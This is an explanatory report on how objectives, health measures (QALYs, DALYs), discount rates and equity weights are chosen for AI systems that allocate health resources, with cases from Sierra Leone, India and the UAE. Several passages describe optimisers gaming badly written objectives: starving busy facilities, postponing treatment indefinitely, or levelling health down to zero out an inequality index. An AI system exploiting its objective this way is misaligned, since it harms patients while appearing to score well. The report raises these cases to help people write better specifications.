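# Setting, holding and auditing the objectives of AI systems that allocate population health resources

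## What the system would do and how near it is

Health systems never have enough money, staff or medicine for everything that would improve people's health, so ministries, insurers and hospitals have long used committees, formulas and spreadsheets to share them out. An *allocation system* is an AI system that recommends or decides how to share health resources across a population.

A region might have 10 million dollars to divide next year between child nutrition, mental health and road safety. Today a committee of officials reads the proposals, hears from doctors and local politicians, and settles on a split. An AI system could be involved in three ways. It could provide *analysis*, such as an estimate of how many crashes a set of guard rails would prevent, and leave the rest to the committee. It could make a *recommendation*, proposing a split for officials to accept or change. Or it could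 take *action without prior approval*, moving the money itself month by month as new data came in, with officials looking at the results afterwards.

Health systems allocate resources at four levels. A national ministry divides money between regions, each region divides its share between programmes, each programme chooses between treatments (such as talking therapy or drugs for depression), and each clinic decides which waiting patient to see next. A country can use AI at one level and not the others, so the claim that it "uses AI to allocate care" means little unless it specifies the level and how much of the decision is delegated to AI.

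### Why an optimiser needs the trade-offs in writing

The *objective* is the written quantity, with its weights and limits, that the system tries to maximise. A *constraint* is a limit that any answer must stay within, such as the 10 million dollars or the number of nurses. *Optimisation* is the search for the split that scores highest on the objective among those the constraints allow. Planners can first try a policy on a *simulator*, a computer model of a population.

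Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the problem out for patients who compete for beds, tests and staff time:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ · E[u(pᵢ, rⱼ)], subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here πᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i gets resource j and 0 if not, and Cⱼ is how much of that resource there is. The term u is the health the patient gains from getting the resource rather than going without. E is an expected value, since nobody knows the gain in advance.

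Most of the difficulty is in u. Suppose, with invented figures, that the region's next million dollars could buy either a feeding programme worth 300 QALYs or a year of treatment for 1,000 people with depression. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.) If treatment raises each person's quality weight by 0.2, it yields 200 QALYs and the money goes to the feeding programme, but if the rise is 0.4, it yields 400 and the money goes to treating depression. The patients and the treatment could be the same in both cases, with the only difference being how bad depression is judged to be.

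A committee can allocate resources without making that judgement. It can record that it "took account of need, equity and value for money", and members who disagree about the weights can still vote for the same split. This vagueness is useful because it lets them reach a decision by the end of the meeting. An optimiser needs numerical weights, which somebody has to enter, and leaving out a consideration gives it a weight of zero.

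Ferzana also ran a small simulation with 500 invented emergency patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gave the slots and beds to patients above a cut-off for risk until none remained. Another used equally accurate predictions but chose the patients with the largest estimated gain. The second policy scored 18–25% higher, and its lead grew when resources were scarcer. This is weak evidence about real hospitals, because the score measured much the same quantity that the second policy was designed to maximise. The simulation does illustrate that the patient at highest risk is not always the one a bed would help most.

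### What exists in late 2026

No country appears to have handed its whole health budget to an allocation system. Research on AI and health policy is growing fast. Rashidian, Heidarzad-Pahlaviani and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Policy*, counted 58 articles from 2024 and 123 from 2025. Working systems are fewer and narrower in scope.

The closest example of a national system comes from Sierra Leone, where the government provides free care to pregnant women and to children under five. Its National Medical Supplies Agency sends medicines to public facilities once a quarter. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe the system they built with the agency. A model uses past consumption and estimates of the nearby population to predict how much of each product each facility will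 need. An optimiser then divides the central stock to minimise expected unmet demand, meaning the units that patients need but do not get.

Choosing that objective took some thought. Chung and colleagues point out that if the goal were simply fewer stockouts, the occasions when a facility runs out of a product, an optimiser could do well by sending nothing to a few of the busiest facilities and keeping all the others full.

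In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in 5 of its 16 districts, chosen at random. The system increased patients' consumption of the medicines it covered by an estimated 19% in those districts, and the government extended it to all public facilities from the next quarter. This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but it covers 36 products rather than a ministry's budget, and the people who built and ran the system also wrote the evaluation. The gain at smaller facilities was too small to distinguish from chance, and higher consumption doesn't necessarily mean better health. The data end in November 2023.

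A system that formally only recommends allocations can come close to deciding them. Officials in Sierra Leone kept the right to override the system but hardly used it. The overlap between the shares that the algorithm proposed and the shares that facilities received ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The proposals may have been good, or nobody may have had time to check several hundred facilities one by one.

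Delegation has gone further at the level of individual patients. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, about 22% of whom drop out within three months. A call from a health worker helps keep them listening, but the workers can make only a fixed number each week. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI chose whom to call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that over 350,000 mothers benefited.

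SAHELI counts a mother as 1 in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as 0 in any other week, and it tries to maximize the long-run total across all mothers. Health workers can make only a limited number of calls, so each week the software gives every mother a priority score, roughly the amount that a call now would add to her future listening, and the mothers with the highest scores get the calls. The list goes straight to the health workers' phones, and Verma and colleagues describe no step at which a manager approves it. Nobody may have insisted on approval because a mother wrongly left off the list misses only a phone call.

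The calls helped keep mothers listening, which is the system's objective. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, listening fell by 32% less under an early version of the system than with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut the fall by only 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. Evidence on health behaviour is more limited. In a later survey with 1,554 completed interviews, mothers whom the system had picked for a call scored 0.31 on still taking calcium after the birth, against 0.24 for similar mothers without a call. Verma and colleagues also count the result for iron tablets as significant, though its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

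Other examples fit less closely. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a planning method in which a language model helps choose districts for new health facilities. To handle a budget that arrives in yearly instalments, the method includes the sites from earlier years as a minimum in each year's instructions to the model. There is also work on a system for regional health budgets in Thailand. For the United States, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes tools that insurers use to evaluate and decide requests for treatment, and others that identify high-risk patients for outreach. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has brought AI into reviews of treatment requests through a programme called WISeR. Written rules already rank patients waiting for a donor heart.

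| Level | Analysis | Recommendation | Action without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between regions and facilities | Forecasts of demand for medicines in Sierra Leone | Shares of medicines in Sierra Leone, in the account of Chung and colleagues; a research method for siting facilities in Ethiopia | None known |
| Between programmes | Detection of outbreaks and of groups at high risk, as KFF reports | None known | None known |
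| Between treatments | Comparison of a patient's treatment with standards drawn from insurance claims | AI review of treatment requests for US insurers | Some US tools may decide requests; the extent of human review is unclear |
| Between patients | Risk scores for US insurers' members | Lists of patients for outreach | Weekly calls to mothers in India, in the account of Verma and colleagues |

The emptiest row is the one for the region's own problem, the split between programmes, probably because programmes are hard to compare. An optimiser can compare boxes of one medicine, or phone calls of one kind, without much argument because the units are alike. Nutrition and road safety have no such common unit, and choosing a number that makes them comparable is as much a political choice as a technical one.

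### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has promised to delegate much more. On 23 April 2026 its government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) describes agentic AI as systems that can carry out tasks, manage processes and coordinate several actions independently. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI.

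The announcement doesn't mention dividing a health budget. In May the Cabinet approved a national policy on AI in health care and the drafting of a federal law that will cover legal liability and patients' rights, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Health care will also be among the first uses of Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). But Mira is meant to speed up transactions between residents and the state, not to decide how much a region gets for mental health.

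The plan's degree of autonomy is also less clear than it was in April. By August the working principle was "Human leads, AI enables", as the official Huda Al Hashimi put it in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the state news agency WAM described the target as a move to models "supported by Agentic AI" in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This could be a retreat or just looser drafting. The difference matters because "supported by" might cover a clerk who consults a chatbot. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but sees trust and accountability still holding back full autonomy in complex areas.

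In an April commentary, Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan "reckless". They present it as a scheme for AI to act without human intervention. This somewhat overstates the commitment, because the official text uses that phrase to describe what AI models can do today, but the words "autonomous execution and decision-making" gave them good reason to worry. Their strongest criticism is of using speed of adoption to measure success. They call it "a vendor's metric" and write that a ministry can score well on it while its services get worse.

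### For and against delegation

The case for delegation starts from the failures of current health care. About 8 million people a year die in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026). Some 6 million people in the UK are waiting for treatment, and Kenya has 240 radiologists but may need more than 5,000. The institute argues that governments examine the risks of a new tool closely but treat delay as safe, although delay also kills people, and that the fair comparison is between the tool and current practice. Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, a software company that sells health-record systems, has been among the institute's largest funders through his foundation.

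The institute's argument concerns AI in care generally, with examples such as X-ray reports and sepsis alarms. The case for an allocation system also depends on existing resources going to the wrong places and on software sending them to better ones. Evidence from Sierra Leone gives this some support. The agency's earlier spreadsheet missed seasonal swings in demand, and district pharmacists corrected it by hand. About 42% of facilities' requests went unfulfilled, and shortages occurred even when the country had enough stock in total. An earlier project to digitise the supply chain had reached about 8% of facilities after five years. The new system needed no extra staff and cost $30 a month in server fees. Anyone who objects to it has to explain why the agency should have kept using the spreadsheet.

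Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue, however, that an automated mistake can hurt thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake hurts one. They cite the Netherlands, where the state wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued 433,000 welfare recipients over supposed debts. The cases closest to health allocation are in Arkansas and Idaho, where they say algorithms replaced nurses in assessing home care and some severely disabled people lost 20–50% of their care overnight, until courts intervened.

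The critics' case also applies to modern AI, although these systems were simpler. Robodebt worked largely by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. The damage came from acting on a bad rule at scale and making individuals prove it wrong, and a more sophisticated model does not remove either problem. Adding a human reviewer may not solve them either. KFF asks who reviews AI work and what means they have to override it, and the near-perfect overlap in Sierra Leone shows how little an override may change in practice.

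The argument about democratic control is harder to settle. A written objective could strengthen democratic control, because a parliament can debate the weight given to a year of depression but can do little with a committee's minutes about need and equity. The parliament would have to see the weight before the system runs. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh instead expect human oversight to disappear through a series of procurement decisions that attract too little interest to be put to a vote.

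## Choosing a measure of health benefit

To compare programmes as different as child nutrition and road safety, health economists mostly use either the QALY or the DALY (disability-adjusted life year, one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness).

### From a questionnaire to a QALY

The calculation usually starts with patients filling in a short form. A common one is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients pick one of five levels for each, and the levels in order form a code. The code 11233 describes someone who walks and washes without trouble, has slight problems with usual activities, and has moderate pain and anxiety.

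A *value set* is a table, based on public surveys, that converts such a code into a quality weight. Researchers ask members of the public to compare, for example, ten years in the described state with a shorter time in full health. If a person judges the ten years to be as good as 7.5 years in full health, their answer gives the state a weight of 0.75. Statisticians then fit a model to many people's answers and use it to assign a weight to each of the 3,125 possible codes, including those that no respondent considered. States that people judge worse than being dead have weights below zero.

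Suppose, with invented weights, that a patient would live four more years in state 11233, which has a weight of 0.75. Treatment would raise the weight to 0.90 and add a fifth year.

Without treatment: 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 QALYs

With treatment: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 QALYs

Gain: 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 QALYs

Of the 1.5 QALYs, 0.6 come from making four years better and 0.9 from the added year. The choice of value set can change the balance between these two parts, as a recent British decision illustrates.

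### A new value set in Britain

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are good enough value for the health service in England. Its old value set used data from the early 1990s. In April, NICE (2026) opened a consultation on replacing it with a value set for the EQ-5D-5L. NICE expects the new value set to reflect more accurately how people in the UK think about health today, and had adopted it by late August.

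The three impact assessments NICE published with the proposal examined its effects on cost-effectiveness results, on how many decisions qualify for extra weight because an illness is severe, and on equalities and health inequalities. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) says the medicines most at risk of restricted access are those that improve quality of life without extending survival. Lamb writes for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose members sell the medicines, and he is warning of possible restrictions rather than reporting a count of refusals.

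His warning makes sense if the new value set gives poor states of health higher weights than the old one did. For example, the weight for a year with severe pain might rise from 0.3 to 0.5 (the figures are again invented). The benefit of a painkiller that lifts a patient from that state to 0.9 would then fall from 0.6 to 0.4 QALYs a year. The benefit of a drug that keeps the same patient alive for another year, still in pain, would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 QALYs. The life-extending drug would now rank above the painkiller, although neither drug works any differently.

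An allocation system that used the new value set could therefore move money from treatments for pain or depression to treatments that prolong life, even if nobody changed its code or the wording of its objective. Better data about public preferences may well justify this shift, but officials should know how large it would be before the system makes it.

### DALYs count losses

Global health programmes more often use DALYs, which measure what illness and early death take away:

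DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Analysts calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people with a condition by its disability weight and by how long it lasts. Disability weights run in the opposite direction from QALY weights, with 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as being dead.

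Suppose that each year, road crashes in the region from the earlier example kill 10 people who would have lived another 40 years, and injure 50 others. The deaths account for 10 × 40 = 400 years of life lost. If the injuries have a disability weight of 0.2 and last ten years, they add 50 × 0.2 × 10 = 100 years lived with disability. The total is 500 DALYs a year, and guard rails that prevented a tenth of the harm would avert 50 of them.

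Averting a DALY is similar to gaining a QALY, but the two aren't interchangeable. DALYs use disability weights assigned to named conditions, whereas QALYs based on the EQ-5D use patients' descriptions of their own health. DALY studies also commonly use one reference life expectancy for everyone, so a death at 60 counts as the same loss whether 60-year-olds in that country typically live another 15 years or another 25. A QALY calculation would normally use the years the patient could expect to gain. If the region's nutrition team reported in DALYs and its mental health team in QALYs, an optimiser would add the figures without raising an error, and the total would be wrong.

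### Subtracting the health that the money could buy elsewhere

A treatment that produces a lot of health can still leave a population worse off if it costs too much. The *opportunity cost* is the health lost elsewhere when money goes to one use and not another. *Net health benefit* subtracts it:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (added cost ÷ threshold)

The *threshold* is the most a health system will normally pay for one additional QALY. Suppose a treatment adds 1 QALY and costs an extra £28,000. At a threshold of £25,000, the same money should buy 28,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.12 QALYs elsewhere, so the treatment scores 1 − 1.12 = −0.12. At £35,000, the money should buy only 0.80 QALYs elsewhere, so the treatment scores +0.20. NICE's current range is £25,000 to £35,000, and ministers have taken over the power to set it.

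Raising the threshold doesn't make the rest of the health service less productive. If local clinics can produce a QALY for £15,000, then spending £28,000 on the new treatment deprives other patients of about 1.87 QALYs. The population loses 0.87 QALYs overall, even though the treatment passes the £35,000 threshold. The formula gives a good estimate of net health only when the threshold is close to the displaced services' cost per QALY.

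A system that divides a whole budget can manage without a written threshold. It can fund the programmes that yield the most QALYs per pound until the money runs out, and the cost per QALY of the last programme funded then serves as the threshold. A written threshold matters most when a system judges treatments one at a time and has no information about which other services will lose funding.

### Health that arrives later

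Feeding a child may prevent illness decades from now, while treating depression helps this year. *Discounting* reduces the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At an annual discount rate of r, a QALY that arrives in t years counts as 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, so the choice of rate makes a large difference over a generation.

| Rule | What 100 QALYs arriving in 30 years count as today |
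|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 36 |
| 3% a year | 41 |
| 1.5% a year | 64 |
| 3% a year, with the money value of a QALY rising by 2% a year | 75 |

If all 300 QALYs from the region's feeding programme arrived in 30 years' time, they would count as 107 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 192 at 1.5%. Treating depression would produce 200 QALYs this year, so it would score higher at either rate despite producing a third less health.

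The UK began 2026 with two discount rates. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the February guidance for government departments, built the standard 3.5% rate from 1.5% for time preference, which covers impatience and the risk of catastrophe, and 2% for rising wealth. People will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Greater wealth won't reduce the value they place on an extra year of life, so the guidance left out the 2% and discounted health at 1.5%.

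An independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's (2026) *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, then recommended a single rate of 3% for nearly all projects, including health. Departments would convert health into money for each year and discount the money. The effective discount rate on health could be lower than 3%, because the money value of health may rise as people get richer. If it rises by 2% a year, Freeman and Groom expect no material difference from the old practice. At the old 3.5% rate, 100 QALYs in year 30 would then count as 65 under their method, against 64 under the separate health rate. At the new 3% rate, they would count as 75.

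An allocation system that counts QALYs directly could easily get this wrong, because it never converts them into money and so has no step where the 2% growth would be applied. If the operator read about the single rate and entered 3%, the 100 QALYs would count as 41.

The government cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn Budget, and HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2013), changed to match on 28 October 2026. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). The new headline rate therefore doesn't determine the separate rate for health, which anyone specifying a system needs to take from the manual itself.

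Freeman and Groom also recommended keeping a rate of 1.5%, as an exception, for projects that bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. Two programmes in one health budget could then have different rates, and a planner could improve a programme's score a good deal by getting it classified as preparedness.

NICE sets its discount rate separately. Its standard method discounts both costs and health at 3.5% but allows 1.5% in exceptional circumstances, according to Maloney and Afentou's *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*. The lower rate is meant for treatments that may cure people and have long-lasting benefits. In an earlier review of its methods, NICE found evidence for using 1.5% generally, but it kept the standard rate at 3.5%.

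A lower discount rate makes treatments with long-lasting benefits look cheaper per QALY but does not increase the budget. If the cost-effectiveness threshold stays the same, the health service will approve more than it can afford and displace other care. The threshold should therefore fall when the discount rate does.

Health economists also disagree about whether to discount health like money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can save or trade health. He thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health when they are older, which is the reverse of what discounting assumes. His colleague Stuart Mealing, drawing on experience of a NICE committee for rare diseases, says that the discount rate determines whether a benefit 20 years away gets proper weight. Such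 a benefit keeps half its value at 3.5% and about three-quarters at 1.5%.

Discounting health at a lower rate than costs can also lead an optimiser to postpone treatment indefinitely. At a fixed threshold of £25,000, the £28,000 treatment scores −0.12 if given today. If it is postponed for 30 years, with costs discounted at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, its discounted cost falls to about £9,980 but its health gain falls only to 0.64 QALYs, so it scores +0.24. A committee would reject a plan to improve a treatment's score by waiting 30 years, but an optimiser that could choose start dates would postpone the treatment for as long as its settings allowed. With the same rate for both, the score moves towards zero but never turns positive.

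### The disability objection

Suppose a treatment would give each of two people ten more years of life. One has a lasting disability and a quality weight of 0.6, and the other has a weight of 0.9. The treatment counts as 6 QALYs for the disabled person and 9 for the other. If only one of them can be treated, a system that maximises QALYs will choose the person without the disability, and it will do so in every such case.

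Defenders of QALYs reply that the weight describes a state of health, not the worth of a person. The weight also has to be low for treatment of the disability to produce a large gain. A therapy that raised a disabled person from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years would produce 3 QALYs, but if the value set had already assigned 0.9 to life with the disability, the same therapy would produce none.

This is a good answer when a therapy exists, but without one, the low weight brings the disabled person no benefit and still weakens the case for keeping them alive. The surveys used to set the weights add to the problem, because most respondents don't have the condition they are asked to imagine, and people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

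One alternative is to count *equal-value life years*. Every added year gets the same weight, whatever the patient's state of health. Health improvements in years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US non-profit that assesses the value of drugs, reports this measure alongside QALYs. If the common weight is 0.9, each person in the example gains 9.

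Valuing all added years equally ignores differences in patients' quality of life during those years. Suppose two drugs each add ten years, but one leaves patients in constant pain, with a quality-of-life weight of 0.6, and the other leaves them comfortable, at 0.9. Both drugs score 9, so the system has no reason to prefer the second, which any patient would choose.

A system that uses equal-value life years could also give up some total health as measured in QALYs. Suppose it can either extend ten disabled people's lives by ten years each, at a quality weight of 0.6, or treat depression for a gain of 75 QALYs. The first programme produces 60 QALYs but scores 90 in equal-value life years, so the system chooses it and the population gains 15 fewer QALYs than it would have from treating depression. Supporters of equal-value life years would deny that this is a real loss because they think 60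 undervalues the first programme, and more data on either programme would not settle the disagreement.

US law bars some of the uses that objectors oppose. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Medicare may not use a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 rule from the federal health department forbids organisations that it funds, including state Medicaid programmes, to deny or limit care using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The department can rewrite this rule itself, but changing the two statutes requires an act of Congress.

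None of these provisions bans researchers from calculating QALYs, but it is less clear how they would apply to an optimiser. A system that maximised QALYs within a fixed Medicare budget would have no written threshold, but the last programme it funded would still mark a cut-off. A court could reasonably decide that this cut-off is the threshold Congress meant to forbid. Equal-value life years look safer under the provisions on extending life, though a lawyer would have to check each use.

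### What QALYs and DALYs leave out

Health agencies generally accept that QALYs don't capture everything that matters in health care. *Value assessment frameworks* (Michaels, 2022) collects the proposed additions. Patients value privacy, respect and compassion, prefer pills to injections, and like to have a say in their treatment and in where and when it happens. Two services with the same effect on survival and symptoms earn the same QALYs, even if one leaves patients undressed in a corridor. Michaels also cites evidence that general questionnaires such as the EQ-5D may undervalue some of the health problems they do count, including sensory impairment and mental illness.

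Michaels, who has worked as a clinician in the health service and with NICE, suspects that the additions that get adopted are the ones that suit commercial or political interests. A drug company has good reason to argue for extra credit for innovation or the "value of hope", while no company profits from dignity on a ward. He presents this as an argument, not a measured result, but the incentive is real. Some of the additions also conflict. One gives extra credit for a cure, for example, while another favours treatments that don't cure a disease but keep patients alive until better drugs arrive. Others risk counting the same benefit twice, because the survey answers behind the quality weights may already reflect it.

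Carers' health gains are simple to add to patients' gains. If a dementia service raises the quality weight of a patient's daughter by 0.1 for five years because she can sleep again, it produces 0.5 QALYs that would be left out if only patients were counted. But including her gain also means that treating a patient with a devoted family counts as a larger benefit than treating one who lives alone, who may need the service more.

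Financial protection matters most where families pay for their own care. Two programmes might each produce 100 QALYs, while one of them also saves 50 families from selling their land to pay a hospital. QALYs and DALYs would score these programmes equally. An objective could include the number of families spared ruinous bills, but it would then need to specify how many years of life sparing one family is worth, and neither value sets nor disability weights include that figure.

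Economists have worked most formally on the omission of productivity. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2026) describes each person by their health state, remaining lifetime and productivity, which ranges from 0 to 1. Productivity-adjusted life years weight each year of life by productivity. In one of the paper's examples, a person in full health with 20 years to live and zero productivity has 20 QALYs but no productivity-adjusted life years.

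Hansen and colleagues include household and community work in their definition of productivity, so a retired grandfather who looks after children would not score zero, but someone too disabled to do any of this work would. This makes the disability objection stronger. Michaels recounts that NICE once considered giving weight to a treatment's wider effects on society. It recognised that this could discriminate and suggested using average values to avoid the problem, but dropped the proposal after consultation. Hansen and colleagues keep health and productivity as separate quantities even where they combine them in one score, so anyone who wants to challenge the weight on work can at least see it.

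An optimiser gives no weight to a benefit that its objective omits, so whoever writes the specification has to settle these matters beforehand and record the answers. The record would be most useful if it also showed how each rejected option would have split the money. The people approving the objective ought to know if changing the discount rate would move the region's million dollars from nutrition to depression.

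| Choice | What the specifier should record |
|---|---|
| Unit | QALYs, DALYs or equal-value life years, and how to convert results that arrive in another unit |
| Quality weights | The questionnaire, the value set and its version, whose answers it uses and in which years researchers collected them |
| Added years of life | Whether a year counts for less when the patient has a disability, and the legal advice on that choice |
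| Opportunity cost | The threshold and the evidence for it, or a statement that the fixed budget sets the cut-off |
| Time | The rates for health and for costs, any growth in the value of health, how far ahead the system looks, and whether it can postpone a programme |
| People | Patients only, or carers and other relatives too |
| Benefits outside the unit | For dignity, financial protection and productivity: a weight, a minimum standard, or an explicit zero with a reason |

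## Deciding whose health gain counts for more

Once programmes report their benefits in a common unit, the simplest objective is to add the units up, counting every QALY the same whoever receives it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, explain why this isn't neutral. They define social welfare as an average of people's benefits, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice, and it sends resources to whoever would gain the most from them, however well or badly off that person already is. The Indian phone-call system works this way, directing calls to the mothers whose listening should increase the most rather than to those with the most dangerous pregnancies.

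An *equity weight* is a multiplier that makes a health gain count for more or less depending on who receives it. People who want such weights disagree about who should get the larger ones.

### Three patients and one course of treatment

Suppose a hospital can treat only one of three patients (all the figures are invented):

| Patient | Healthy years so far | Further healthy years without treatment | Further healthy years for a typical person of that age | Gain from treatment |
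|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30 with kidney disease | 29 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Man of 50, ill since childhood | 25 | 10 | 27 | 6 |
| Woman of 80 with a sudden infection | 70 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

A system that maximises total health treats the woman of 30. The best argument for this rule is that people who didn't know which patient they would be might well choose the rule with the largest expected gain. The hardest objection to answer is the disability objection to QALYs, which also applies to patients who respond less well to treatment because they are poor.

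*Priority to the worse off* favours the man. Without treatment he will have had 35 healthy years in his life, compared with 49 for the younger woman and 70 for the older one, and an extra year plausibly matters more to someone who has had few. But absolute priority would allow the whole budget to be spent on giving one very sick patient a few more days, so a workable version has to state how much priority the worse off get.

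*Severity* concerns only patients' future loss of health, and which patient has priority depends on whether the planner measures that loss as a proportion or in years. The woman of 80 has priority if it is measured as a proportion, because she will lose all the health she could still expect. Many people also feel the strongest duty towards a patient who is about to die. But she loses only 6 healthy years, while the woman of 30 loses 25 and so has priority if the loss is measured in years.

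The British health economist Alan Williams developed the *fair innings* argument in the 1990s. It holds that everyone has a claim to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps 70 years, and that people who will fall short of it have a stronger claim than those who have already had it. The argument therefore puts the woman of 80 last. This fits the common view that a death at 25 is worse than a death at 85, but it also seems to make an old woman's pain count for less, although it hurts her as much as it would a younger person. Women live longer than men on average, so a system that applied the rule to groups would also count women's gains for less.

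A *lottery* would give each patient a one-in-three chance. Nobody can influence the result by lobbying, and it doesn't rank anyone's life below anyone else's. It works well when the patients would gain similar amounts. If one would gain ten years and another a week, drawing lots seems hard to justify because it ignores that difference.

Some people would also consider *responsibility*, because they think it unfair for someone who looked after their health to wait behind someone who didn't. Suppose the woman of 30 damaged her kidneys with a drug she started taking at 15, in a home where the adults took it too. A system would have to estimate how responsible she was for her illness, using records that mostly reflect how poor she was. People would also tend to apply this criterion inconsistently, since few who would give smokers lower priority would do the same to skiers with broken legs.

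### Putting a number on inequality

A *social welfare function* turns a distribution of health into the single score an optimiser needs. Hansen and colleagues derive the usual form from a few conditions. The central one is that moving some healthy life from a person with more to a person with less should improve the score, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second. A plain sum fails this test because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. The conditions lead instead to a sum in which each extra year a person gets adds less than the one before. A further condition, that switching from years to months must not change how distributions are ranked, makes each person's contribution a power function of their healthy life. The conditions don't fix the exponent, so somebody still has to choose how quickly the value of an extra year falls.

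The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the best-known version in 1970, for incomes. Applied to health, it is:

H = [(1/n) × Σᵢ hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here hᵢ is person i's healthy years, n is the number of people and ε is *inequality aversion*, which measures how much total health a decision-maker would give up for a more equal distribution. A distribution in which everyone had exactly H healthy years would be just as good as the actual one. When ε is 0, H is the ordinary average. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so H is the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product of their healthy years). As ε grows, H approaches the healthy years of the worst-off person.

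Suppose two groups of equal size expect 60 and 70 healthy years. Plan A adds 2 years to the better-off group, and plan B adds 1.5 years to the worse-off group.

| Inequality aversion | H under plan A (60 and 72) | H under plan B (61.5 and 70) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.00 | 65.75 | A |
| 1 | 65.73 | 65.61 | A |
| 2 | 65.45 | 65.48 | B |
| 11 | 63.35 | 64.34 | B |

At an inequality aversion of 2, plan A scores 2 ÷ (1/60 + 1/72) = 65.45 and plan B scores 2 ÷ (1/61.5 + 1/70) = 65.48. Plan B becomes the better plan once inequality aversion rises above about 1.85.

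The *Atkinson index* is 1 − H ÷ average, the share of total health that the decision-maker would give up to have the rest shared equally. It measures inequality well but makes a dangerous objective. Before either plan takes effect, the index is 0.6% at an inequality aversion of 2. An optimiser told to minimise the index could reach zero by cutting the better-off group from 70 healthy years to 60. That cut would lower H from 64.6 to 60, so an optimiser that maximised H would never make it.

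Surveys suggest that the public's aversion to inequality is far higher than 2. In 2017, Matthew Robson and colleagues reported a median of about 11 from an online survey that put trade-offs of this kind to 246 members of the English public. They estimated that this means counting a gain to the poorest fifth of the population six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth. In the example, plan B would then beat plan A even if it gave the worse-off group only four extra months, a choice that few health ministers would defend in public.

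The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In another English study from 2017, Shehzad Ali and colleagues found that the share of people giving extremely inequality-averse answers fell by 19 percentage points when the question described a specific health programme instead of an abstract one. The share was also 11 to 21 points lower online than in face-to-face discussion groups. The median person was averse to inequality in every version, so it is hard to defend an inequality-aversion value of zero, which ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis uses, as the public's view. The surveys are much less helpful for choosing between values of 2 and 11.

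The specification also has to state which quantity the number applies to. In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) study systems that repeatedly share a few identical resources among a fixed population and learn who benefits as they go. The researchers apply the power formula to each person's expected benefit, which is their chance of getting the resource multiplied by the benefit if they get it. After any single round, everyone who missed out has an actual benefit of zero, which makes several of the usual functions uninformative.

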